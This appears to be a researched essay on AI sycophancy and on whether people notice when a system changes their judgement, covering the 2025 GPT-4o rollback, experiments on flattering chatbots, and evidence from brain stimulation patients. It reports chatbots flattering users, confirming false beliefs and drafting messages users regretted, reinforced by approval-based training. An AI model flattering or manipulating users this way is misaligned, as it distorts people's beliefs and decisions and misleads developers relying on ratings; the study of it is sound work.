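On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

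The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that a response was good.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's evaluations before release also missed the problem, and that testers had instructions about tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some testers still felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. User approval had helped to cause the fault, so using it to decide whether the model was ready led to a correlated failure, in which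 two checks miss the same fault for the same reason.

A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), had already found that AI assistants were generally sycophantic, probably in part because people prefer sycophantic answers. But OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

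The episode shows that user ratings can push a deployed model towards flattery. It provides little evidence about whether flattery changes users, since the update lasted only a few days and many users complained about it.

### What flattery does to a user's judgement

Controlled experiments provide better evidence on that question. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that on average the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the figures may not describe current chatbots.

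Shaoshuai Meng disputed the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, objecting that people flatter one another in real life and that highly rated online comments may not reflect this (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that no single human baseline is perfect and that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often want an outside opinion.

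The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The reply or chatbot either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received endorsement and those who received disapproval.

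| Experiment | Participants | "In the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. Neither a warm tone nor labelling the replies as human or AI significantly changed these ratings. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

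Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to return for similar advice. Training on approval can favour influence only if the replies that change people's judgement also earn more approval, as they did here.

An important gap in the study is that nobody received a neutral reply. In pilot work, participants often took neutral replies as endorsement. The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of an endorsing adviser and a disapproving one, and some of that difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The study also measured only Americans' intentions right after a single conversation.

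The experiments also did not test whether people's standards for advice drift over repeated use, as the novelist's do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that comes closer, in which conversations with a sycophantic AI left users less satisfied with real-world social interactions. The paper's own main result, stated in its title, bears on whether people can resist an influence they know about.

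### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured how often such patterns occur in Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for potential distortion. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

The researchers found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. That would be about 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers assume for illustration. Personal topics carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

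In these conversations, the chatbot most often confirmed something the user already believed, for example that relatives or the government were spying on them. It seldom invented falsehoods. The user then built on the confirmation and asked for more, and in most groups of similar conversations, the potential for distorted beliefs grew as the conversation went on.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. A typical reaction was "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because many users would never return to the conversation to report what happened.

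In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations that had led users into false beliefs received more approval than average. Conversations that had led to actions or value judgements at odds with the user's own values received much less, probably because the signs used to identify them often included regret. Users marked the chatbot down when they recognised the harm, but they had no reason to do so when they still held the false belief. A developer who relied on these ratings would correct the mistakes that users notice, but might reinforce the others.

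Preference models could in principle correct for the bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Having more answers to pick from barely changed the share of chosen answers that were harmful. The preference model therefore showed little of the users' bias, but it offered no real protection against harmful answers.

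The study covers only one company's chatbot, two of the four researchers worked for that company, and the company's own models did the grading. The ratings also can't show what the same users would have thought of a different reply. But they come from real use and are consistent with the experiments.

### Penalising change, and the problem of good advice

One proposed remedy is to penalise a system for changing its user's preferences. This needs a baseline, which Carroll and colleagues define as the way the person's preferences would have developed without the system. The rule can forbid any departure from that baseline or, less strictly, subtract points for each departure. The novelist's rating of flattery rose 5 points, from 3 to 8, so a penalty of 2 for each point would reduce the flatterer's total from 39 to 29, just below the candid chatbot's 30.

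The first difficulty is that nobody can observe how she would have developed without the chatbot, so the developer has to estimate it. The second, more serious difficulty is that candid replies may change her too. If she takes them seriously, she may learn to notice weak dialogue and become a harsher judge of her own chapters. Good editors, teachers and therapists change people's standards on purpose, and Carroll and colleagues note that such influence may be the whole point of an educational or therapeutic system. A penalty on all change would apply to a good editor's influence as well as a flatterer's. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only acceptable strategy under the strict rule is to do nothing.

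Another rule proposed to deal with this would let a system influence people only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of preferences they could come to have, including their original one. This permits a language course that the student welcomes both before and after. But a single objection blocks any action. Bob's sceptical and conspiracy-minded selves disagree, so again the system is not allowed to act.

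The size of a change in someone's beliefs doesn't show whether the change is good. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate their beliefs before and after reading an AI's answer. Detailed answers with moderate confidence changed people's beliefs most, but people would also want those qualities in a good adviser. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories, and another in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

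A more useful test, which Sharma and colleagues apply to deference, is whether people end up with false beliefs or act against their own values. A change in behaviour does not count by itself. Anyone can check beliefs against known facts. Values are harder to check, because the researchers usually can't tell from a conversation what the user's own values are, and the conversation may have changed them. Regret is some evidence, but most of the users who had acted on false beliefs showed no regret.

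A developer can avoid part of this problem by judging the methods a system uses. Lying about a booking, staying silent about a serious risk, or praising a chapter no matter how bad it is is wrong whether the person's earlier or later preferences count. Developers can test for these behaviours directly, for instance by submitting a good chapter and a deliberately spoiled one and comparing the replies. They can also change how a chatbot gives advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it present several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think before it takes a side.

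Such tests would not settle the case of a chatbot that gives accurate, well-argued answers and, over many months, changes what a person cares about. A good teacher might do the same. But a company that trains its chatbot on approval profits if the new preferences are easier to satisfy, so the user's later approval is weak evidence that the change was good.

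## Whether people notice that their judgement has been influenced

If people could reliably notice when a system had changed their judgement, they could oversee it themselves without much risk. A patient would report that a new implant setting had made him reckless, and a novelist would discount praise that had made her overrate her work. The evidence on whether people notice such changes comes from volunteers under magnetic stimulation, patients with brain implants and people reading AI-generated text. Much of it is indirect, and one of the most cited experiments failed to replicate.

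Noticing an influence can mean several things, and a person may manage one of them without the rest.

| What the person may know | How somebody could check |
|---|---|
| That the system acted | Read a log of its actions |
| That the action had an effect on them | Compare what they do with and without it |
| How large the effect was | Measure their judgement before and after |
| Whether they endorse the effect | Ask them, once they know the rest |

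A person can be wrong about the action, the effect or its size, and someone else can discover the mistake. But only that person can give their endorsement, because it is a judgement about how they want to be.

### A magnetic pulse and a choice of hand

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that sets off a current in the brain tissue underneath. A strong enough pulse over the motor cortex, the area that sends commands for movement, makes a muscle twitch on the opposite side of the body.

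*Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (Brasil-Neto, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1992) tested whether a magnetic pulse could also bias a choice. Healthy adults were asked to choose which index finger to extend only after they heard the coil click. The researchers aimed the coil at the left or right motor cortex, at areas further forward or, as a control, into the air. When people responded within 200 milliseconds of a pulse to the motor cortex, they more often chose the hand opposite the stimulated side. Slower responses showed no such bias, and neither did responses to pulses further forward. The researchers reported that the volunteers were unaware of the bias, and concluded that an outside influence can affect how a person prepares a movement while leaving the experience of choosing intact.

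These volunteers knew that the coil had fired, because its click was their signal to move. If the result is right, they did not notice that the coil affected their choices.

Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, doubted that the pulses had influenced which hand the volunteers chose. Hallett was also an author of the 1992 paper. They pointed out that the volunteers knew where the coil was before each pulse, which might have drawn them towards one hand. Fast responses made up only 7% of the trials over the motor cortex and less than 2% of the trials elsewhere, too few for a proper statistical test, and the 200-millisecond cut-off was arbitrary.

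In their own version, six volunteers had a coil on each side of the head, and the pulse came from either side at random. Half the pulses went to the scalp over the motor cortex, at a strength just too weak to make a muscle twitch. For the other half, the coil was at least 5 cm from the head. The researchers asked the volunteers to respond as fast as possible, and about a quarter of the responses to pulses on the scalp took less than 200 milliseconds.

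Sohn and colleagues did not find the bias. Volunteers chose the hand opposite the pulse in 45% of trials with the coil on the scalp and 47% with it in the air. Among fast responses, the counts were 53 of 119 and 62 of 137, about 45% in both cases. Pulses strong enough to cause a twitch made no difference either. They also failed to reproduce the result of a 1990 study in which the direction of the current seemed to influence which hand people chose.

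Only 11 people took part in the three experiments, so a small bias could have gone undetected. Sohn and colleagues conclude that simple pulses over the motor cortex are not enough to affect which movement a person selects, but other kinds of stimulation might be. Still, their study was better designed than the 1992 experiment, and it removes most of the support for the earlier finding. If the 1992 volunteers' own expectations produced the bias, that experiment showed people failing to notice a habit of their own and provides no evidence about a machine's influence.

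The 1992 result is nevertheless still cited, sometimes in a stronger form than the original. Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026), in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, write that people "unwittingly exposed" to the stimulation "could be reliably induced" to move a particular finger. But the volunteers in the 1992 experiment heard every pulse, and the bias appeared in only a small minority of responses.

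Even a real bias of this kind would be very hard to feel, because it appears only across many trials. Someone who lifts the right finger once cannot know that they would have lifted the left without the pulse. To detect the bias, they would have to keep count and compare, as the experimenters did.

### Hypomania after deep brain stimulation

Patients with implants provide better evidence that stimulation can change a person's mind, although most of it comes from case reports and small groups. The usual target in Parkinson's disease is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Its upper, outer part deals mainly with movement and its lower, inner part mainly with emotion. Current that reaches the emotional part can cause hypomania, in which people talk more, sleep less and may act on impulse. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso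 and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies and found that such episodes were mostly early and temporary, though the studies varied too much in method and quality to pool.

Estimates of how often deep brain stimulation elevates mood vary. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) cites a rate of about 4% for hypomania. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) gives 4% to 15% for elevated mood, a broader category that includes episodes that don't meet the criteria for a psychiatric diagnosis. Neither figure shows how many patients failed to notice the change, because clinicians count episodes but don't record patients' awareness of them in any standard way.

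Coutinho and colleagues describe a 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history whose case shows how uneven insight can be. In the year or so after surgeons placed his second electrode, he had three short episodes, all after clinicians switched on a particular low contact on the left electrode. In the first, he noticed the change himself and reported feeling "hyper" and impulsive at home.

The second began in the clinic. He had been calm and said little, but 15 minutes after a change of settings he was agitated and talkative, and he clapped loudly, kicked and walked backwards during a gait test. He could not stop laughing, yet he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognise that he was being impulsive. Clinicians turned the current down and he improved, but the symptoms returned at home, and in a restaurant he grabbed a waitress. He described doing things he both wanted and did not want to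 do. A local neurologist changed the settings again, and the symptoms stopped.

Two weeks later, the clinic switched the contact on again in a planned test and filmed it. Before and after each change, the patient filled in a mood questionnaire on which lower scores mean a better mood. His score was 51 at the start, −4 with the left contact on, and 46 after the clinic restored the original settings. So he could report a large change in mood, although he had denied euphoria in a similar state two weeks before. But his rating of his own excitement was a poor guide to his behaviour. It rose only from 2 or 3 out of 10 to 5, although he was pacing the room and had grabbed an examiner's leg.

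This was one patient in an open test, but the result suggests that how clinicians ask matters. Asking him the same set of questions before and after a change of settings gave a much clearer answer than asking whether he felt euphoric.

The clinicians also had trouble finding the cause, even though they could observe the patient from outside and had the full record of the device's settings. At first they thought the right electrode was responsible, and only a detailed comparison of all the settings they had tried pointed to the left one. It would be unreasonable to expect the patient to find the cause by introspection.

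### What patients and their families report

Relatives' ratings can help check the patient's own account. Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, looked back at 48 patients in Tel Aviv. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians broadly agreed about the patient's personality and speech. More than a year later, caregivers and clinicians rated both as significantly worse, while the patients' own ratings had not changed significantly. On a questionnaire about traits such as apathy and disinhibition, the total scores given by families worsened by 11.7 points on average, and those given by patients worsened by 3.7.

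The contrast is less sharp than it seems. The change in the families' answers on that questionnaire was of borderline statistical significance. On a six-point scale for speech, patients lowered their own ratings by 0.56 points, which just missed statistical significance but was more than the clinicians' 0.33. Patients therefore seem to have noticed the decline in their speech.

*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Pham, Solbakk and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in Oslo. After three months of stimulation, relatives reported that patients thought less before acting, while the patients reported no significant change in their own impulsiveness. But only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed that questionnaire both times. Overall, the two sets of ratings did not differ significantly, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons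 they made. On another questionnaire, the patients did report a drop in their own persistence.

Neither study had a comparison group without stimulation, so Parkinson's disease itself or the large cuts in medication after surgery could explain some of the change. When a patient and a relative disagree, the studies also can't show who is right, because an exhausted spouse may see more change than there is. The studies suggest only that some patients probably underestimate changes that people close to them can see, and that clinicians should ask both the patient and someone close to them.

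Other patients notice the change and find it distressing. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and da Silva, 2024) describes a 46-year-old woman who experienced depression, heightened sexuality and self-alienation, the sense of having become a stranger to herself. The review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes a study in which Thomson interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after. They described changes in personality, though for some patients stimulation had restored the personality they had before the illness. Few seemed to have known beforehand that such changes were a risk, which may have made the changes harder to recognise.

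This testimony shows that some patients notice a change, but not how common this is, because patients who feel that something is wrong are more likely to say so and to end up in a case report. Someone who correctly senses a change may also blame the wrong cause. Beeker and colleagues describe a notoriously thrifty man who began to gamble within a month of starting stimulation, ran up debts and had to sell his house. Although the timing suggested that the implant was responsible, the urge stopped when doctors changed his Parkinson's medication, while the stimulation continued.

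### A warning above the chat

Chatbot users may not need to feel flattery working if they know about it in advance and can allow for it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis they had registered beforehand. They reused the live chat about a real conflict from the work of Cheng and colleagues, this time with 2,610 people and only a flattering chatbot, a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw a plain chat window. The others saw a banner above it throughout the conversation:

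- **AI notice:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery warning:** a notice that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- **Flattery and harm warning:** the same text, with a sentence on the negative effects on people's relationships and well-being.

The researchers report differences from the plain window as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). At a d of 0.15, about 56% of one group would score above the other group's average, so these effects are small.

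The AI notice had no detectable effect on any measure, which matters for laws that rely on disclosure. Both warnings made people somewhat more sceptical. Trust in the chatbot's morals fell by 0.18 with the flattery warning and 0.16 with the longer one. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with either warning, as did its perceived objectivity. People who saw a warning were also less inclined to use the chatbot again, but they felt as understood and cared for as people who saw no banner.

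In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people more sure that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, so a useful warning should also reverse these effects. The table gives d for each banner, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Banner | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
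| Flattery warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Flattery and harm warning | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

All six intervals include zero, so none of the banners reliably reduced the influence, but this does not show that they had no effect. The researchers had decided in advance that a benefit below 0.15 would be too small to matter. Only the intervals for the AI notice and the longest warning clearly rule out a benefit of 0.15 or more, and only for willingness to repair. Those two banners might still have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20. A large benefit is very unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

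For the same reason, the difference between what people thought of the chatbot and how it affected them may be smaller than the researchers suggest. The fall in trust (0.11) counted as significant and the fall in people's belief that they were right (0.09) did not, but the two falls are nearly the same size.

The experiment also lacks two things that would help to answer the question about introspection. Every group talked to a flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove. And nobody asked the participants whether they thought the chatbot had influenced them. Participants may have believed the warnings about a general tendency but assumed that their own conversation was an exception. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this possibility and mention earlier research in which people accepted that a bias affects others but doubted that it affected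 them.

Their other main explanation is that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot, whereas flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings did not reduce. They cite Chan and Sengupta, who found that flattery between people affected behaviour even when its targets saw that it was insincere. If flattery from chatbots works the same way, a user could know exactly what the system was doing and still end up too sure of being right.

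### Misjudging which source made the difference

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people know how much an AI has influenced them. The researchers asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw Amazon's description of each product. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after four actual reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative.

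After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it from 1 to 5. The study measured influence as the change in rating from one step to the next. On average, the AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points in the direction of its sentiment. The summary had much more effect when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same effect in either position.

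Participants then ranked the description, the AI summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. Between the summary and the reviews, they gave the higher rank to whichever had influenced them more in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28% of cases, they underestimated the AI's influence, ranking the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases.

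These figures don't fit well with another in the paper, that the summary had the larger influence in only 27% to 28% of all cases. If all of them are right, participants almost never ranked the summary higher when it did have the larger influence. That is hard to believe, because their rankings did follow actual influence to a modest degree. The direction of the error is therefore clearer than its size. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

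A bigger difficulty is that the researchers asked about helpfulness, and a source can influence people without helping them. Someone might reasonably say that the reviews were more useful while knowing that the summary, which came first, had set their opinion. Asking directly about influence would have produced better evidence. The stakes were also low, since nobody spent any money, and opinions about garbage bags are probably easier to change than opinions about a marriage.

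Even so, the study suggests why greater scepticism may not protect people. Most participants already preferred the reviews to the AI summary, but the summary still influenced their judgement. Wang and colleagues propose showing users afterwards which source changed their minds. This requires a rating from before they read the source. Chatbot users could likewise write down their view before asking and compare it with their view afterwards. The comparison would show only how far their view had shifted, and anything else that happened in between could have contributed to the shift.

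### Whether the person would endorse the effect

People can know that a system changed them and be glad of it, as a patient might welcome a return of energy after years of illness. Beeker and colleagues use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of free will to describe what is at stake. People have ordinary desires, such as the desire to gamble, and also desires about which ordinary desires to have. In Frankfurt's view, a person acts freely when they act on a desire they want to have. A reluctant addict does not act freely, because they act on a desire they would rather be without.

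By this standard, the man who grabbed a waitress could still partly judge the effect. He saw that his impulses conflicted with something else he wanted, and he looked for help. Another case that Beeker and colleagues describe is less clear. A 45-year-old man with no criminal record broke into a parked car on a crowded street while hypomanic, and afterwards could not explain why. Beeker and colleagues take his lack of reasons as a sign that he had acted against what he really wanted, but concede that they have no access to these patients' deeper preferences. They also argue that severe depression prevents people from acting on their own wishes, so stimulation that relieves it could make patients more autonomous overall.

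A little direct evidence on endorsement comes from Tel Aviv, where all the patients and caregivers said that the declines in thinking and speech were tolerable compared with the overall improvement. The patients rated the change in their personality as milder than their families did, so they may have been accepting a smaller loss than the one that occurred. But the families saw the larger change and also accepted it, so better information might not have changed the patients' judgement.

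The experiments with AI systems did not measure endorsement. Ibrahim and colleagues told every participant that the chatbot had taken their side because it was instructed to, but only after collecting the ratings. A simple test would have been to then ask participants again whether they were in the right. Those who kept their view would have endorsed it knowing how the chatbot had encouraged it, and those who changed it would have shown that they did not want that influence.

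The same test is harder to run with an implant, because explaining the stimulation to the patient does not stop it. The man who went to the neurologist still felt a conflict between his impulses and his wishes. If stimulation had changed his wishes as well, he would have felt no conflict and had no reason to seek help. If asked, he might have said he felt better than ever.

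## Judging the system with it switched off

Off-state assessment means asking a person to judge a system while it is switched off or after its effect has worn off. This is the most direct way to find out whether a device has changed a patient's wishes. Brain implants suit this approach because most of their effect depends on the current, which a clinician can stop at once.

### A choice between two institutions

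The best-known example is a Dutch case reported in *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004). Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus made a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease manic after three years of treatment. He had delusions of grandeur, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent, meaning unable to make a valid decision about his own treatment.

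When they adjusted the stimulation, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting gave him both tolerable movement and a sound mind. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, the range of usable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed.

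This left him a choice between living in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, and living on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. The doctors asked him while he was not being stimulated, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and entered it under a legal commitment order.

The same answer given during the mania would not have counted as valid consent. But he was also under pressure in the off state, because he was severely disabled and knew that stimulation would bring relief. Glannon (2009), in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, concludes that this distress did not make him incompetent, because even a depressed or desperate patient can understand the consequences of a choice. That is a good defence of his competence, but the off state was still not a neutral condition in which to decide.

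Glannon treats the case as a matter of autonomy. In his view, the man compared two harms and judged the loss of movement to be worse than mania. Another patient might choose differently. Sigmund Freud, for example, refused anything stronger than aspirin for his painful mouth cancer until the end, because he wanted to think clearly. Glannon is troubled that the man used his autonomy to enter a state in which he could no longer reconsider. He argues that the doctors therefore had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. If the man competently refused such reviews, they would have to respect that too.

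Kraemer, in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), treats the case as a question of authenticity, meaning whether a person feels like their real self. She suggests that the man may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's reading is speculation about one patient and lacks the testimony from him that a claim about authenticity would need. Kraemer offers the reading only as a possibility, so the objection matters mainly to anyone who cites her reading as a finding. The objection also applies to the part of Glannon's account that infers the man's reasons from his choice. He may have wanted to walk, or he may have dreaded nursing homes. The case shows that doctors can obtain a usable decision with the stimulator off, but it can't show what stimulation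 meant to him.

### Asking in both states

Meier and D’Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose asking patients with implants about important medical decisions twice, once with stimulation on and once with it off. They point out that stimulation can remove or restore a person's capacity to decide, as it did in the Dutch case, or change what a person chooses while leaving their capacity intact.

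They illustrate the change of choice with a fictional patient, Ruth, whose implant eases her Parkinson's symptoms but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer and must choose between a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place and a harder one that might remove it. She can't face the harder operation with the implant on, but feels able to cope with it when the implant is off. Both times she passes the legal test of mental capacity in England and Wales, which requires her to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision.

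If the two answers agree, Meier and D'Sa see no need to investigate further. If they differ, the clinician and patient have five options:

| Way to settle the conflict | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer given in the patient's usual state | The patient will probably live with the result in that state | The usual state may change, for example if stimulation has to be reduced |
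| Follow the latest answer | The patient has had the most time to think | The patient may spend little time in the state that produced it |
| Follow the earliest answer | It often comes from the usual state | The patient had the least information, and the law gives priority to later competent decisions |
| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state, then ask again | It gives the most detailed picture | It is slow, and the patient always reads the reasons in one state or the other |
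| Redesign the treatments on offer until both answers agree | It removes the conflict | It may leave the patient with little real choice |

Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one option for every case, because that would require deciding what makes a preference authentic. But recording the patient's reasons word for word is useful whichever rule the clinician follows. Such a record would have supplied some of the testimony that Richter finds missing from the Dutch case, although patients can't always separate the effect of stimulation from their own reasoning.

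### A randomised trial with one patient

Asking a person once with the system on and once with it off can mislead, because other things in their life change too. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa* reports a pilot study that included a month without stimulation, during which patients did not know whether the stimulation was on. Two patients got worse that month and recovered when stimulation resumed. For another patient, the comparison fell in a personally difficult month, which may have hidden any effect.

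Repeating the comparison helps separate the device's effect from such coincidences. In an n-of-1 trial, one patient switches repeatedly between two conditions in random order. *Application of n-of-1 treatment trials in schizophrenia* describes this as ordinary trial and error with added protection against bias, and recommends it for long-lasting, fairly stable illnesses. Researchers have mostly used such trials to measure symptoms, but the same design could test whether an implant changes a patient's judgement.

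Before surgery, or at least before a major change of settings, the patient should write down what they value, what they hope to gain and which changes they would not accept. A thrifty man might write that he never wants to gamble with the family's savings. Beeker and colleagues support judging treatment partly by such personal goals, because standard symptom scales can miss improvements that matter a great deal to the patient. The statement also sets the questions for judging the treatment in advance, so nobody can choose them later to get the answer they want.

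Each change of setting needs a washout period for the effect of the previous setting to fade. According to *Randomized crossover trial on motor and non-motor outcome*, the effects of changing an implant's settings in Parkinson's disease last from minutes to hours. But in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation as advanced Parkinson’s disease treatment (ADAPT study)*, Piña-Fuentes, Beudel and colleagues (2019) planned to compare adaptive, conventional and no stimulation during surgery to replace the battery, which allowed washouts of only one to three minutes. They had half the patients start without stimulation so that leftover effects would not distort the baseline.

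The person scoring the results should not know which setting was on. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* describes early work in which adaptive stimulation improved movement scores by 66% in unblinded assessments and 50% in blinded ones. Piña-Fuentes and colleagues planned to have two neurologists rate video recordings without knowing the setting. Written transcripts would be better for a test of judgement, because a returning tremor on video would reveal the setting.

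It is harder to keep the patient from knowing whether the system is on. In *Blinding integrity of dorsomedial prefrontal intermittent theta burst stimulation in depression*, Bengtsson, Frick and Gingnell (2023) asked 49 patients to guess whether they were receiving real or sham magnetic stimulation. After one session 74% guessed correctly, though this fell to 56% by the last session. A patient with an implant will also often guess that it is off when their stiffness returns. Comparing two settings that control movement equally well would reduce this problem.

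Finally, someone who knows the patient well should report what they notice in each period, without seeing the patient's own answers or knowing the setting. Beeker and colleagues suggest that close relatives may be best at noticing small but important improvements. Knowing the patient well should also help them notice a change for the worse.

### Why six pairs give 1 in 64

Suppose a clinician suspects that a setting makes a patient reckless with money, and runs a trial with six pairs of periods. The setting is on for one period in each pair and off for the other, and a coin toss decides which comes first. At the end of every period, the patient says how much of their savings they would put into a risky investment. In all six pairs, the amount is higher with the setting on.

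If the setting makes no difference, the patient would have given the same two answers in each pair whichever way the coin fell. The coin only decided which answer would carry the label "on". Leaving ties aside, the higher answer had a 1 in 2 chance of getting that label, and the tosses were independent, so the chance of it happening six times is:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

The 1 in 64 chance applies if the clinician predicted the direction beforehand. If six results in either direction would have counted as evidence, the chance doubles to 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. Five of six pairs in the predicted direction would be much weaker evidence. The chance of at least five is 7 in 64, or about 11%, because there are six ways for exactly five pairs to go in that direction and one way for all six to do so.

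Fewer pairs also give weaker evidence. *Protocol for combined N-of-1 trials to assess cerebellar neurostimulation for movement disorders* describes a trial with three pairs of one-month periods, each pairing a month of effective stimulation with a month of sham stimulation. Without a real effect, all three pairs would still favour the effective stimulation 1 time in 8. Combining the results of ten participants therefore makes the evidence much stronger.

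The calculation requires a random order. If the setting were always on first and the patient's condition worsened steadily, the "on" period could look better in every pair even if the setting did nothing. The washout matters too, because the calculation assumes that one period does not affect the next.

A result of 1 in 64 means that a setting with no effect would produce such a consistent result once in 64 trials, not that there is a 1 in 64 chance that the setting is harmless. The calculation also leaves out the size of the effect. Nor does it show whether the patient has become reckless or has recovered from excessive caution, which the statement of values from before surgery can help determine.

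The main drawback is the time the trial takes. Six pairs of two-week periods, each period preceded by a two-day washout, take 192 days. Shorter periods would make the trial easier but miss changes in mood that take weeks to develop.

### When switching off doesn't work

Symptoms often return when stimulation stops, so the patient has to judge the treatment while ill. *The ventral capsule and ventral striatum*, a review of implants for depression, describes an early study of three patients with very severe depression. Their average score on one depression scale fell from 35.7 to 24.7 after a week of stimulation, then rose to 33.3 after a week without it. During a later sham phase, two of the three became so much worse that doctors had to restart stimulation. A patient's answer in that state may reflect the depression as much as their view of the implant.

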